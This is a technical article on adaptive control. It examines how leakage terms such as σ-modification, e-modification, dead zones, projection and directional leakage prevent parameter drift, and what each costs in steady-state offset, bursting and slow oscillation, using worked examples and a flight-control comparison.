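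For the scalar plant, any reference value within a wide range will do. But for the two-parameter plant of Hovd and Bitmead under a constant input, a reference pair $(a, b)$ predicts the output correctly only if its ratio $b/(1+a)$ matches the true one, about 0.41. Their initial estimates, $a = 2$ and $b = 6$, give a ratio of 2, so ordinary leakage toward that pair would pull the model away from the right prediction. Hovd and Bitmead write that "a good portion of luck" is needed for reference values to fit, and that leakage therefore usually harms steady performance. Their method, directional leakage, pulls only along directions about which the data give no information.

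### Strongly and weakly taught parameters

In the scalar plant, learning slows with the square of the error, so even a weak pull leaves a noticeable offset. In many other problems, the push toward the right value is proportional to the distance from it. The lost performance is then easier to calculate, and depends on how strongly the data constrain each parameter.

Let $\theta^*$ be the best value of a parameter, and let the task loss, a measure of how badly the system performs, be $\tfrac12 h(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^2$. The curvature $h$ sets how fast the loss rises as $\hat\theta$ moves away from $\theta^*$. In a simple prediction problem, where the parameter multiplies an input signal and the loss is half the average squared error, $h$ is the average squared size of that signal. Reducing the signal's size from 1 to 0.1 therefore lowers $h$ from 1 to 0.01. Persistent excitation keeps this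 curvature above a positive level for every combination of parameters.

Now add a pull, $\tfrac12\sigma(\hat\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$. The system comes to rest where the two slopes cancel:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{h\,\theta^* + \sigma\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}}{h+\sigma}.$$

This is a weighted average of the best value and the reference value. The distance left to the best value is a fraction $\sigma/(h+\sigma)$ of the original distance. Since the loss goes with the square of the distance, the share of the achievable improvement that the pull forfeits is

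$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{h+\sigma}\right)^2.$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$, this share is about 0.8% when $h = 1$, 25% when $h = 0.1$, and 83% when $h = 0.01$. The same pull therefore loses very little of the improvement for a parameter that the data constrain strongly, but most of it for one that they constrain weakly. The distance between the reference and the best value affects how much improvement is available, but not the percentage lost.

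A forfeited share of 83% can be a small loss in absolute terms, at least at first. If the best value lies 1 away from the reference, the achievable improvement is 0.5 for the strongly taught parameter and 0.005 for the weakly taught one. The pull reduces each by about 0.004, so a test under the usual conditions might show almost no damage.

The difference appears when conditions change, for example if the weak signal later rises from 0.1 to 1. Because of the pull, the weakly trained parameter has covered only 9% of the distance to its best value, so the loss jumps to 0.41, compared with 0.5 if the parameter had never moved. The stronger signal will eventually train the parameter properly, but the first responses will be poor. This kind of loss can occur in situations that are rare in the data but important when they arise.

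There is a case for the pull even here, because weak signals also teach unreliably. The calculation so far assumes that the data point exactly to $\theta^*$. With noise, they point to a value that misses it by a random amount with some variance $v$. If $D$ is the distance from the reference to $\theta^*$, comparing the expected squared errors shows that the pull improves the final estimate when

$$v > \frac{\sigma D^2}{2h+\sigma}.$$

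For $D = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the pull improves an estimate only if the typical miss (the square root of $v$) exceeds 0.22 when $h = 1$ and 0.91 when $h = 0.01$. The weakly taught parameter has a higher threshold, but with the same measurement noise and the same amount of data, a signal ten times weaker also makes the typical miss ten times larger. If the miss is 0.1 for the strong signal, it is 1 for the weak one. The pull then makes the strongly taught estimate slightly worse and the weakly taught one slightly better, because more of what it erases from the weakly taught one is noise.

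These formulas assume a loss with a single minimum and constant curvature. If the minimum is a line of equally good values, as in Hovd and Bitmead's example, moving along the line doesn't change the loss, so a pull in that direction only selects one of those values. If there are several separate minima, a pull can keep the system near a mediocre one close to the reference, and the fraction above will then underestimate the lost performance.

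They also assume that the system has had time to settle, which may take a long time for the parameters that lose most. If each parameter moves at a rate equal to the total slope, a parameter with $h = 0.01$ and no pull covers only about 10% of the distance to its best value in the first 10 time units. With a pull of $\sigma = 0.1$, it covers about 6%. If adaptation stops there, most of the missing improvement is due to the weak signal, and removing the pull would recover little of it. After 300 time units, the parameter without a pull has covered 95% of the distance, while the one with the pull has covered only 9%.

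## When does the pull itself cause oscillation?

Besides leaving a steady-state offset, a pull can delay settling, because it keeps moving the estimate even when the estimate is working well. *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (Hsu and Costa, 1987) showed that bursts can arise "solely due to the forgetting factor", its name for leakage, even though engineers had introduced leakage to make adaptive systems more robust. An earlier conference version, *Bursting Phenomena in Continuous Adaptive with a Forgetting Factor* (Hsu and Costa, 1986), had concluded that some established results in the literature needed revision.

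### How a pull undoes what the system has learned

The learning term in an adaptation law depends on the error, but the σ term does not. As Volyanskyy, Haddad and Calise explain in *A New Neuroadaptive Control Architecture for Nonlinear Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, the σ term therefore dominates the update once the error is small and pulls the estimate toward the reference value. If that value is a poor approximation of the right one, the error can grow again. Learning then restores a useful estimate, and the cycle can repeat.

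Blažič, Matko and Škrjanc point out in *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law* that in the extreme case, when a system's input signals vanish, only the leakage remains active and the system loses its current estimates. They add that the balance between learning and leakage depends on the size of the signals. If all signals become ten times smaller, the learning term becomes a hundred times smaller, while the leakage term stays the same. Small signals may therefore allow a pull to dominate even if it normally has little effect.

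The scalar plant of Karafyllis and Krstic is simple enough to follow through such a cycle with an approximate calculation. We use their values $\theta = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\Gamma = 10$, drop the cubic term ($q = 0$), and set a weak pull toward zero of $\sigma = 0.01$, with no disturbance. The controller's estimate $\hat\theta$ must be at least 2 to keep the plant from running away.

Starting from $y = 0.5$ and $\hat\theta = 0$, $y$ rises to 0.8 and dies away within about two time units, while $\hat\theta$ climbs to about 4.5. The learning term $\Gamma y^2$ is then practically zero, so the pull removes 1% of the estimate per time unit unopposed. After about 82 time units, $\hat\theta$ falls below 2. From then on, deviations grow instead of shrinking, but $y$ is still far too small to measure.

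By the time $y$ has grown back to a visible size, at around time 195, the estimate has fallen to about 0.65. The output then jumps to 0.43, almost ten times the error of 0.045 at which the system finally settles. This burst provides a lot of information for learning, which raises $\hat\theta$ to about 3.4. Another quiet period follows, then a burst of about 0.30 some 115 time units later, and one of about 0.23 some 85 time units after that.

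During a burst, the pull is too slow to have much effect, so $\Gamma y^2 + (\hat\theta - 2)^2$ stays almost constant. The estimate therefore ends up about as far above 2 as it was below 2 before the burst, and another quiet period follows. The peak of the burst is the initial shortfall divided by $\sqrt\Gamma$, here $1.35/3.16 \approx 0.43$.

In this idealised plant, a weaker pull delays the burst but does not make it smaller. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the output again returns to about 0.43, but after roughly 1,950 time units instead of 195. The burst is therefore "large" in Tsakalis's sense, meaning that its size does not vanish as the perturbation causing it shrinks to zero. Here, the pull is the only perturbation.

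Real plants always have some noise, and a little of it makes the bursts smaller. Suppose small disturbances keep $y$ from falling below about 0.001. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the deviation starts growing from 0.001 when $\hat\theta$ passes 2, so the burst comes at about time 107 and reaches only 0.14. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the burst would reach about 0.04. Learning resumes sooner, so the pull has less time to undo what the system has learned. The worst bursts of this kind therefore occur in systems that have been working almost perfectly.

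This is consistent with the proof that leakage keeps the system bounded. The inequality for $V$, the combined measure of output and parameter error, limits how far the system can go but doesn't rule out swings within that limit. For the undisturbed plant, it allows $y$ to return to about 0.95 for any $\sigma$ below 1, so a burst of 0.43 is well within the bound.

### How long the swings last

As the bursts shrink, they turn into regular oscillations around the equilibrium. Karafyllis and Krstic list poor transients among the weaknesses of the σ-modification but do not analyse these oscillations. Linearising their equations gives the period and the rate of decay.

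Let $y_s$ be the settled output, which for $q = 0$ satisfies $\Gamma y_s^2 = \sigma(\theta - c)$. Write $v$ for a small departure of $y$ from $y_s$, and $w$ for a small departure of $\hat\theta$ from its settled value $\theta - c$. Keeping only terms proportional to $v$ or $w$,

$$\dot v = -y_s\,w, \qquad \dot w = 2\Gamma y_s\,v - \sigma w.$$

The first equation says that the output falls while the estimate is above its settled value. The second says that the estimate rises while the output is too large, apart from the small correction $-\sigma w$. Each variable sets the other's rate of change, so when the output reaches its settled value the estimate is still off, and it carries the output past. Solutions of the form $e^{\lambda t}$ must satisfy

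$$\lambda^2 + \sigma\lambda + 2\sigma(\theta - c) = 0.$$

If $\sigma$ is less than $8(\theta - c)$, the roots are complex and the system oscillates. The swings shrink in proportion to $e^{-\sigma t/2}$, so they fall to 37% of their initial size after a time $2/\sigma$, which is the decay time in the table. The table uses $\theta - c = 2$ and $\Gamma = 10$.

| $\sigma$ | Settled error | Period of the swings | Decay time | Share of a swing left after one period |
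|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 4.5 | 4 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 10 | 20 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 31 | 200 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 99 | 2,000 | 95% |

A weaker pull therefore leaves a smaller final error but lets the system oscillate for longer. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.01 cuts the final error by a factor of seven and multiplies the decay time by fifty. A designer who judges the system after a long run under stable conditions will prefer the weak pull. But if conditions change every hundred time units, the system with $\sigma = 0.01$ will spend most of its time away from the settled point, so its final error of 0.045 is a poor measure of its performance.

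These figures hold only near the settled point. After the large initial error described above, the first quiet interval with $\sigma = 0.01$ lasted about 195 time units, six times the period in the table. The intervals shorten toward 31 time units as the bursts shrink.

The learning speed $\Gamma$ does not appear in the equation for $\lambda$. Faster learning makes the settled error smaller, which weakens learning by just as much, so the period and the decay time stay the same. Raising $\Gamma$ from 10 to 1,000 would make the offset ten times smaller and leave the ringing as slow as before. The cubic term has a small effect. With $q = 0.5$, as in the simulations by Karafyllis and Krstic, the decay time for $\sigma = 0.5$ drops from 4 to about 3.3, and the period barely changes.

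Strengthening the pull would stop the oscillation in this plant only if $\sigma$ reached 16, and the output would then settle at about 1.8. Moving the reference value sacrifices much less task performance. For a pull toward $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the last term of the equation becomes $2\sigma(\theta - c - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a reference value of 1.5, the period doubles to 9.5 while the decay time stays at 4, so only 9% of a swing remains after one period. The oscillation disappears at reference values of about 1.94 and above.

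### Why leakage can both prevent bursts and cause them

Hovd and Bitmead's statement that sufficiently strong leakage can eliminate bursting is compatible with Hsu and Costa's result, because the two concern bursts with different causes. Noise can cause bursting by moving the parameters toward values that make the loop unstable, and a pull toward a safe reference brings them back. The pull itself can cause bursting if its reference is unsafe, because it moves safe parameters into the unstable range.

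The controller with adjustable parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which illustrated bursting without leakage, can also illustrate both cases here. Each step multiplies a deviation by $g = a - b\,\theta_1$, where $a$ and $b$ describe the plant, so the loop is stable only while $g$ is between $-1$ and 1. As long as the output stays constant, a weak pull toward zero moves $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ along the line of equally good values to the point nearest zero.

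With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, that point is $\theta_1 = -0.25$ and $\theta_2 = 0.25$, which gives $g = 0.75$. Deviations shrink by a quarter at each step, so the pull keeps the controller in the safe range and counteracts the drift that would otherwise lead to a burst. With $a = 1.5$, the plant is unstable without control, and the nearest point is $\theta_1 = 0.25$ and $\theta_2 = -0.25$, which gives $g = 1.25$. As the pull moves the controller toward this point, $\theta_1$ falls below 0.5 and the loop becomes unstable. Learning can resume only after the output departs from its target.

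The designer does not know $a$, so cannot tell from the formula alone which of the two cases applies. Rey, Johnson and Dasgupta studied this problem in *On tuning leakage for performance-robust adaptive control*, for a controller that tracks a target behaviour. They approximated the average motion of the parameter estimates for small adaptation steps, starting from an arbitrary setting that keeps the loop stable. They drew this motion as a map of arrows, one for each setting, which shows whether the estimates come to rest inside the stable region or leave it. They examined the σ-modification and a variant whose leakage grows with the error. For both, they concluded that the leakage constant has to suit the environment as well as the plant when the external signals provide too little excitation.

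Whether the pull causes oscillation depends on the environment as well as the plant. Suppose a vibration $d = D\sin(\pi t)$ disturbs the scalar plant. By the same rough averaging as in the earlier examples, the vibration alone supplies enough error to keep $\hat\theta$ above 2 as long as $\sigma$ is below about $0.25D^2$. That limit is 1.0 for $D = 2$ and 0.0025 for $D = 0.1$. If the control acts 0.05 time units late, $\hat\theta$ must also stay below 28.5, which requires $\sigma$ to be above about 0.001 when $D = 2$.

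A machine that alternates between these two levels of vibration therefore needs a $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.0025. If vibration in the calm periods is only 0.05, the upper limit falls to about 0.0006, and no constant $\sigma$ satisfies both limits. In this plant, the designer should then give up the upper limit, because with $\sigma$ at 0.001 the settled error in calm conditions is only 0.014, whereas passing 28.5 would make the loop unstable.

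Rey, Bitmead and Johnson (1991), in *The dynamics of bursting in simple adaptive feedback systems with leakage*, studied bursting in simple examples of a controller that tracks a target behaviour, an echo canceller, and a predictor that forecasts a signal from its own past. All three can burst when the input is not persistently exciting. Rey and colleagues showed that the bursts are oscillations of the adaptive system, and analysed them as bifurcations. A bifurcation is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour, such as from rest to oscillation, that occurs when some quantity passes a threshold.

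In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström gives an example without leakage, in which the controller's model omits a constant disturbance. With a target output of 1 and Åström's other settings, the system comes to rest at the target if the disturbance is below about 0.95. Above that threshold, the resting point is unstable and the output bursts, but it remains bounded because the loop's ordinary dynamics dominate when deviations are large.

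Leakage changes the thresholds. According to Rey and colleagues, preventing disturbances of a given size from causing bursts requires an appropriate level of leakage. With leakage, they could also bound the signals during a burst. The bursting is then transient, and they could estimate how long it lasts. The scalar plant's bursts are also transient. The pull causes them, as in Hsu and Costa's finding, and they fade because the settled point is stable. Engineers can plan for a fading burst more easily than for one that keeps returning, if the machine can withstand the first few peaks and nothing restarts the cycle.

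Rey and colleagues also note that leakage reduces performance in normal operation, when there are no bursts to prevent. Raising the leakage to withstand a rare, large disturbance therefore worsens performance the rest of the time.

### Corrections that are too strong or too late

A pull can also cause oscillation with no learning for it to undo. Suppose a system at $x$ corrects its distance from the reference $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$ once per step:

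$$x' = x - g\,(x - x_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x'$ is the next value. Each step multiplies the deviation by $1 - g$. With $g = 0.5$, a deviation of 1 becomes 0.5 and then 0.25. With $g = 1$ it disappears in a single step. If $g$ exceeds 1, the correction overshoots and the deviation changes sign at every step. With $g = 1.5$, it goes from 1 to $-0.5$ to 0.25, which still converges. If $g$ exceeds 2, each overshoot is larger than the deviation it was meant to remove, so with $g = 2.5$ the sequence is 1, $-1.5$, 2.25.

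Now suppose that the correction uses the reading from the previous step. If $e_k$ is the deviation at step $k$,

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - g\,e_{k-1}.$$

Solutions of the form $\lambda^k$ satisfy $\lambda^2 - \lambda + g = 0$. When $g$ exceeds 1/4, the roots are complex and the deviation oscillates. The complex roots have size $\sqrt g$, so the oscillation grows once $g$ exceeds 1. A gain of exactly 1, which would remove the deviation in one step without the delay, now never settles. If the deviation has been 1 for two steps, it continues as 0, $-1$, $-1$, 0, 1, 1 and then repeats. This happens because each correction is based on the deviation one step earlier, even if that deviation has already been removed.

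Longer delays lower both thresholds further.

| Age of the reading, in steps | Oscillation starts above | Growth starts above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.15 |

For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the largest stable gain. A correction that removes 20% of the deviation per step is cautious when the readings are fresh but unstable when they are ten steps old. The pull in the hearing aid example, with a gain of 0.01, would be safe at any delay in the table.

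Learning can overshoot in the same way. In standard adaptive control, a large adaptation gain can cause high-frequency oscillation, which Nguyen and Ishihara set out to avoid in *Robust Adaptive Optimal Control Modification with Large Adaptive Gain*. When learning and a pull act on the same parameter in discrete steps, their strengths add. With a task loss of curvature $h$, a pull of strength $\sigma$ and a step size of 1, each update multiplies the distance from the resting point by $1 - h - \sigma$. If $h = 1.9$ and there is no pull, the factor is $-0.9$ and the estimate converges. Adding a pull of 0.2 changes the factor to $-1.1$, and the estimate diverges.

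An engineer who sees an oscillation should identify its cause before adjusting the pull, because weakening the pull can calm an overshooting correction but prolongs a cycle of forgetting and relearning. The remedy for overshoot is a smaller gain or fresher readings. Its swings are usually fast, repeating every two steps without delay and about every six at the stability limit with a one-step delay. The cycle of forgetting and relearning is slow, with a period that grows as $1/\sqrt\sigma$. Slightly reducing the pull can distinguish the two. If the swings then die out sooner, the correction was too strong or too late. If they become slower and more persistent, the pull is probably undoing something that the system has to keep relearning, and a better reference value will help more than a weaker pull.

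## Which corrections prevent drift at a lower cost?

A constant pull acts on a parameter even when the parameter has not drifted, so it can leave an offset and cause slow oscillations. Control engineers have tried to apply the correction only when drift does harm, or only in the directions where it does harm. Most of these restrictions require the designer to know something about the plant or its disturbances in advance.

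### Limits on the parameter

One restriction is to switch the pull off while the parameter is small. *Robust Adaptive Control* (1984), a conference paper, proposed a pull that acts only when the parameters' norm (their combined size) exceeds a chosen bound $M$. For the scalar plant $\dot y = \theta y + u + d$, this switching σ-modification gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \Gamma y^2 - \sigma_s\hat\theta, \qquad \sigma_s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |\hat\theta| \le M,\\ \sigma & \text{if } |\hat\theta| > M.\end{cases}$$

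In practice, designers usually let $\sigma_s$ rise gradually beyond $M$ to avoid rapid switching.

With the earlier values ($\theta = 3$, $c = 1$, $\Gamma = 10$, $q = 0.5$), $\sigma = 0.5$, $M = 20$ and no disturbance, the estimate levels off at 4.19, so the pull never acts and the output goes to zero. A constant pull of the same strength would have left an error of 0.31. By the same rough averaging as before, the estimate drifts up to 20 in about 100 time units under the vibration $d = 2\sin(\pi t)$ and stays there. The output then swings by 0.11, compared with 0.58 under the constant pull.

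The saving depends on the bound $M$. The controller needs an estimate of about 2, so with $M = 1$ the pull would still be acting when the system settled, and the offset of 0.31 would return. If the control acts 0.05 time units late, $M$ must also stay below 28.5, where the loop becomes unstable. *Robust Adaptive Control* proved that the tracking error goes to zero if the plant has no unmodeled dynamics. According to *General Robust Adaptive Law for Tuning Controllers* (1986), switching σ keeps ideal properties like this one, which are lost with a constant σ, a dead zone or an error-scaled pull.

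Parameter projection replaces the pull with a boundary that the estimate cannot cross. *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems* (2011) describes a smooth version with a thin layer just inside the boundary. Let $\vartheta$ be the norm at which the layer begins and $\varepsilon$ its thickness. The function

$$f(\hat\theta) = \frac{\|\hat\theta\|^2 - \vartheta^2}{2\varepsilon\vartheta + \varepsilon^2}$$

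is 0 at the inner edge of the layer and 1 at the boundary. Inside the layer, the law multiplies the outward part of each update by $1 - f$ and leaves the rest alone. With $\vartheta = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, an estimate of 21 rises at about half its normal speed, and an estimate of 22 cannot rise at all. Steps back toward zero keep their full size.

Both methods let the estimate drift within the limit, so the allowed region must exclude dangerous values. This is easy for the scalar plant, where any limit between 2 and 28.5 works. It is harder for the two-parameter plant of Hovd and Bitmead, whose true values are $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.7$. That point lies 0.99 from zero, and the controller makes violent moves near $a = -1$, $b = 0$, which lies 1.00 from zero. A norm bound with any useful margin would include both points. Projection can use a different shape, such as a rectangle that requires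 $b$ to be at least 0.1, but the designer must then know the sign of $b$ and its minimum magnitude.

Projection did not prevent the bursts that Tsakalis simulated, because the allowed set included the values near 4 that made the loop unstable. When Tsakalis let the algorithm use its measurements to narrow the set, the first burst was about as large as before, but later ones were much smaller because the first had supplied much of the information needed for the narrowing. A second run began with the strong command and had no large burst, but its final set was much wider and the remaining errors lasted longer.

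### A pull that fades with the error

Narendra and Annaswamy (1987), in *A new adaptive law for robust adaptation without persistent excitation*, gave the output error a second role. It drives learning as usual, and its size also sets the strength of the pull. In the scalar plant, this e-modification becomes

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \Gamma y^2 - \nu\,|y|\,\hat\theta,$$

where $\nu$ is a constant. The pull now fades as the error does, so a system that performs well should forget more slowly. Narendra and Annaswamy showed that without disturbances the errors die out exponentially if the signals are persistently exciting.

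With $\nu = 0.5$ and the usual start from $y = 0.5$ and $\hat\theta = 0$, the estimate in a step-by-step calculation settles at about 3.6 and the output goes to zero, which removes the offset of 0.31. However, the equations also have a resting point at an output of about 0.10, where learning and the pull balance. A system that starts close enough to this point settles there, even with no disturbance. This is why e-modification does not keep all the ideal properties.

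Under e-modification, learning in this plant shrinks with the square of the error, while the pull shrinks only in proportion to it, so the pull still dominates when errors are very small. If noise keeps the average size of $y$ at 0.001, the estimate takes about 1,200 time units to fall from 3.6 to 2, after which deviations grow again. A constant pull of 0.5 would cause the same fall in just over one time unit, so e-modification makes forgetting about a thousand times slower in this case but does not stop it.

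A lasting vibration keeps the error from fading, so the pull persists too. Under $d = 2\sin(\pi t)$, the estimate settles near 6 and the output swings by about 0.39, more than three times as much as with the switching pull. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) also warn in their textbook, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, that e-modification may perform poorly under large oscillatory disturbances.

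Blažič and colleagues scaled the pull by the squared size of the signals that multiply the parameters. Learning and the pull then keep the same ratio when all signals grow or shrink together. In the scalar plant, with a reference value of zero, their law becomes

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \Gamma y^2\,(1 - \sigma'\hat\theta),$$

so an estimate that starts lower can never rise above $1/\sigma'$. A $\sigma'$ of 0.05 puts the ceiling at 20, and a calm system settles with no error. In other plants, a disturbance can drive learning in proportion to the signals while the pull shrinks with their square. The pull is then too weak when the signals are small. To keep the parameters bounded in such cases, Blažič and colleagues added a second pull, proportional to the signals' size.

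### Stopping adaptation when errors are small

A dead zone stops the update whenever the error is below a threshold $e_0$:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = \begin{cases} \Gamma y^2 & \text{if } |y| > e_0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Stopping adaptation when the swings fall below a threshold involves no pull toward a reference, so it never undoes useful learning. In the vibrating scalar plant, a threshold of 0.2 stops the estimate near 11.5, where the feedback is strong enough to keep the swings below the threshold. If the vibration is three times as strong, the estimate can rise to about 32 before it stops, which is unstable when the control acts late. The designer therefore has to set the threshold to suit the largest expected disturbance.

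A high threshold also hurts performance, because the controller learns nothing from errors below it. In Tsakalis's simulation, the disturbance never exceeded 0.5 and the threshold was 0.6. The bursts were much smaller than with fixed projection, but the error during the strong command was larger, peaking near 2 for a command of only 1. The root-mean-square error also increased.

A dead zone guarantees that the prediction error eventually stays within its threshold if the plant does not change and the threshold exceeds the disturbance's effect on the error. Tsakalis proved that no comparable guarantee exists when the true parameters move, however slowly. For example, suppose a single parameter can range from $-4$ to 4, its true value is $-4$, the input is 1, and the dead zone allows prediction errors of up to 0.1. The estimate settles within 0.1 of $-4$. The input then drops to zero, and the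 true value moves to 4 at a speed of 0.01, which takes 800 time units. With no input there is no prediction error, so the estimate does not change. When the input returns to 1, the error is at least 7.9.

A slower plant only lengthens the wait, and a smaller threshold doesn't help, since the error is zero throughout the move.

Vibration causes another problem for a dead zone, because an oscillating error passes through zero twice in every cycle. An error that swings to twice the threshold still spends a third of its time below it. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, published in August 2026, therefore bases the decision on a running average. If $z_k$ is the measured vibration at step $k$, the controller computes

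$$z_{\mathrm{rms},k} = \sqrt{\gamma\, z_{\mathrm{rms},k-1}^2 + (1-\gamma)\,z_{k-1}^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{n+1},$$

which approximates the root mean square of the last $n$ samples. It freezes its parameters when this value falls below a threshold.

Juan Augusto Paredes Salazar and Ankit Goel tested the rule on a half-metre aluminium beam clamped at one end. One shaker disturbed the beam at 20 cycles per second, a second shaker applied the control force near the middle, and a laser measured the movement of the tip. The controller had 30 adjustable coefficients and updated them every 0.005 seconds. The threshold was 0.05 millimetres, equivalent to a steady swing of about 0.07 millimetres to either side. They averaged over ten samples, or one cycle of the disturbance.

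Without the stopping rule, the controller first suppressed the vibration, but its coefficients kept drifting and the vibration later grew. With the rule, the coefficients stopped changing and the beam stayed quiet. The same happened in a simulation designed to make drift likely. The experiment used a disturbance of one fixed frequency, which the controller's design took into account. Paredes Salazar and Goel leave a proof of boundedness for future work. Tsakalis's example still applies to this kind of rule, because while the vibration is absent, a plant can change without raising the average.

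### Directional leakage

The methods so far treat all parameters alike, even when the data determine some combinations of them well and others hardly at all. Hovd and Bitmead apply leakage only to the combinations that the data do not determine. Let $\phi$ be the list of measured signals and $e_k$ the prediction error at step $k$. Their law is

$$\hat\theta_k = \hat\theta_{k-1} + P\,\frac{\phi_{k-1}\,e_k}{\kappa + \phi_{k-1}^{\mathsf T}\phi_{k-1}} + r\,(I-P)\,(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} - \hat\theta_{k-1}),$$

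where the constant $\kappa$ limits the learning step and $r$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull. The matrix $P$ is a projection in the geometric sense, unrelated to the parameter limits above. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in the informative directions and removes the rest, while $I - P$ does the opposite. Learning therefore acts only in the informative directions and the pull only in the others.

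In their two-parameter plant with a constant input of 1, every pair $(a, b)$ on one line predicts the correct output of 0.41. Suppose the reference pair is $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which wrongly predicts an output of 1. Directional leakage brings the estimate to about $a = 0.21$ and $b = 0.50$, the point on the line closest to the reference, so the wrong reference causes no steady error. Ordinary leakage with a $\sigma$ of 0.1 would leave the prediction about 0.05 too high, according to the weighted-average formula for a constant pull.

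The estimate is still wrong along the line. If the input jumps from 1 to 2, the model predicts 0.91 for the next step and the plant produces 1.11. The drifted pair from the earlier example ($a = -0.5$, $b = 0.21$) predicted 0.62, so directional leakage more than halves the error in this case. The remaining error doesn't drift, but it depends on the reference the designer chooses, and a worse reference would make it larger.

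To find $P$, Hovd and Bitmead add up the matrices $\phi\phi^{\mathsf T}$ over a window of past data that spans several periods of the input. They then take the directions in which this sum is largest. The input determines the number of directions, with one for a constant and two for each sine wave. Without noise, $P$ becomes constant once the effects of the starting conditions have died out.

Estimating $P$ is harder in practice. Noise adds some signal in every direction, so the sum alone may not clearly separate the informative directions from the rest. Drift can continue in any direction the designer wrongly counts as informative, while leaving out an informative direction lets the pull bias a parameter combination that the data could have determined. After the command changes, the window still contains old data, so the law may temporarily block learning in directions that have just become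 informative.

The first of the two simulations added directional leakage to the earlier run with a step input and measurement noise, where the estimates had wandered along the line. With the initial estimates as the reference pair, the new estimates settled at a point on the line and showed no significant drift.

The second simulation tested the method inside the controller described earlier. The command consisted of two sine waves, with periods of 360 and 45 samples, and could determine only four of the five unknown parameters. Hovd and Bitmead estimated the parameters by least squares, with a forgetting factor that gave old data a time constant of 500 samples. Forgetting makes the estimator increasingly sensitive in directions without fresh data, so they also capped its gain. Directional leakage stopped the drift in all five estimates, although noise still moved them slightly.

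In the simulation, directional leakage stopped the drift, and the controller followed its command as well as it did without leakage. The drift was less than about 2% of any parameter's value and never reached a dangerous region, so the simulation doesn't test whether the method prevents bursts. Hovd and Bitmead call the early performance "appalling", even though the initial estimates looked good. Their stability result concerns long-run behaviour, and before then the estimates can still pass through values where the controller makes violent moves. Where that is a serious risk, they suggest adding parameter projection.

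Blažič and colleagues considered the opposite, a pull only along the current signals, and rejected it because the parameters could still drift in all other directions. Rigling and Schniter's *Subspace Leaky LMS* (2004) describes a method similar to directional leakage for adaptive filters. It leaks only in directions the input does not excite, and keeps the low computational complexity of the least mean squares method.

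### A comparison on an aircraft model

Emami and colleagues compared three of these methods on a simulation of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a model of a fixed-wing aircraft. The adaptation law changed the weights of a small neural network during flight so that it learned the difference between a simplified linear model and the simulated aircraft. The controller used the network's output to follow roll, pitch and yaw rate commands in a 10-knot wind. With 20 neurons, the weights appeared to converge without any correction, so this test mainly measured how much the corrections worsened performance when there was no drift to prevent.

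| Adaptation law | Mean absolute error in pitch rate | Increase over unmodified law |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.000278 | – |
| e-modification | 0.000331 | 19% |
| σ-modification | 0.000445 | 60% |
| Dead zone | 0.000461 | 66% |

The pitch-rate command had a size of 0.02 for the first 40 seconds, so the largest of these errors was only about 2% of the command. All three methods also made the network's estimate of the unknown dynamics less accurate.

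In a test by Emami and colleagues, raising $\sigma$, which sets the strength of each pull, affected the two pulls differently. In the σ-modification, a larger $\sigma$ reduced the average norm of the weights but increased both the tracking error and the estimation error. In the e-modification, where the pull scales with the error, a larger $\sigma$ reduced both errors but did little more to keep the weights small, as their norm hardly changed.

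The three methods appeared only to hurt performance in the smaller network, but they outperformed the unmodified law when the network had 70 neurons and its weights drifted. Emami and colleagues report that all three then prevented the drift and improved both tracking and estimation, with e-modification performing best. Both tests used one simulated aircraft and a few settings, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on other plants.

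NASA and Boeing flight-tested neural-network controllers on a modified F-15B. Emami and colleagues report that later versions added dead zones and a term that shrank the weights. Results improved markedly by 2009, but the engineers had also changed the network's inputs, so these corrections alone may not explain the improvement.

### What the designer must know in advance

| Method | Required knowledge | Effect of a wrong guess |
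|---|---|---|
| Constant pull | No bounds, but a good reference value lowers the cost | Lasting offset or slow oscillation |
| Switching σ | Limit on the size of the right parameters | Too low: the offset returns. Too high: drift can reach unstable values |
| Projection | Region containing the right parameters and, ideally, no unstable ones | Too small: the controller cannot reach the right values. Too large: bursts continue |
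| e-modification | No bounds | Offset or slow forgetting when small errors persist |
| Dead zone | Limit on the disturbance's effect on the error | Too low: drift continues. Too high: useful learning stops |
| Stopping on average error | Acceptable error and a suitable averaging time | Too strict: adaptation never stops. Too lax: it stops early |
| Directional leakage | Number of directions that the data determine | Too many: drift continues. Too few: the pull biases good estimates |

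A designer who knows the range of safe parameters can use switching σ or projection with almost no loss of performance in calm conditions. A dead zone is more suitable if the disturbance has a known limit and the plant does not change. Directional leakage requires neither the parameter range nor the disturbance limit, but it works best when the designer knows the frequencies in the command. A constant pull is still useful when the designer lacks this knowledge.

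A pull that stays on during periods without input can also help when the plant changes during those periods. Tsakalis's proof for moving parameters assumes that the estimate does not change while the prediction error is zero, and a constant pull breaks this assumption. In the example with a range from $-4$ to 4, a pull toward zero would return the estimate to the middle during the 800 time units without input. When the input returned, the error would be about 4 instead of 7.9. Directional leakage would do the same, since no direction is informative without input. Switching σ, projection, e-modification and the dead zone would leave the estimate near $-4$, because they do not act on a parameter that is within its limits and produces no error.

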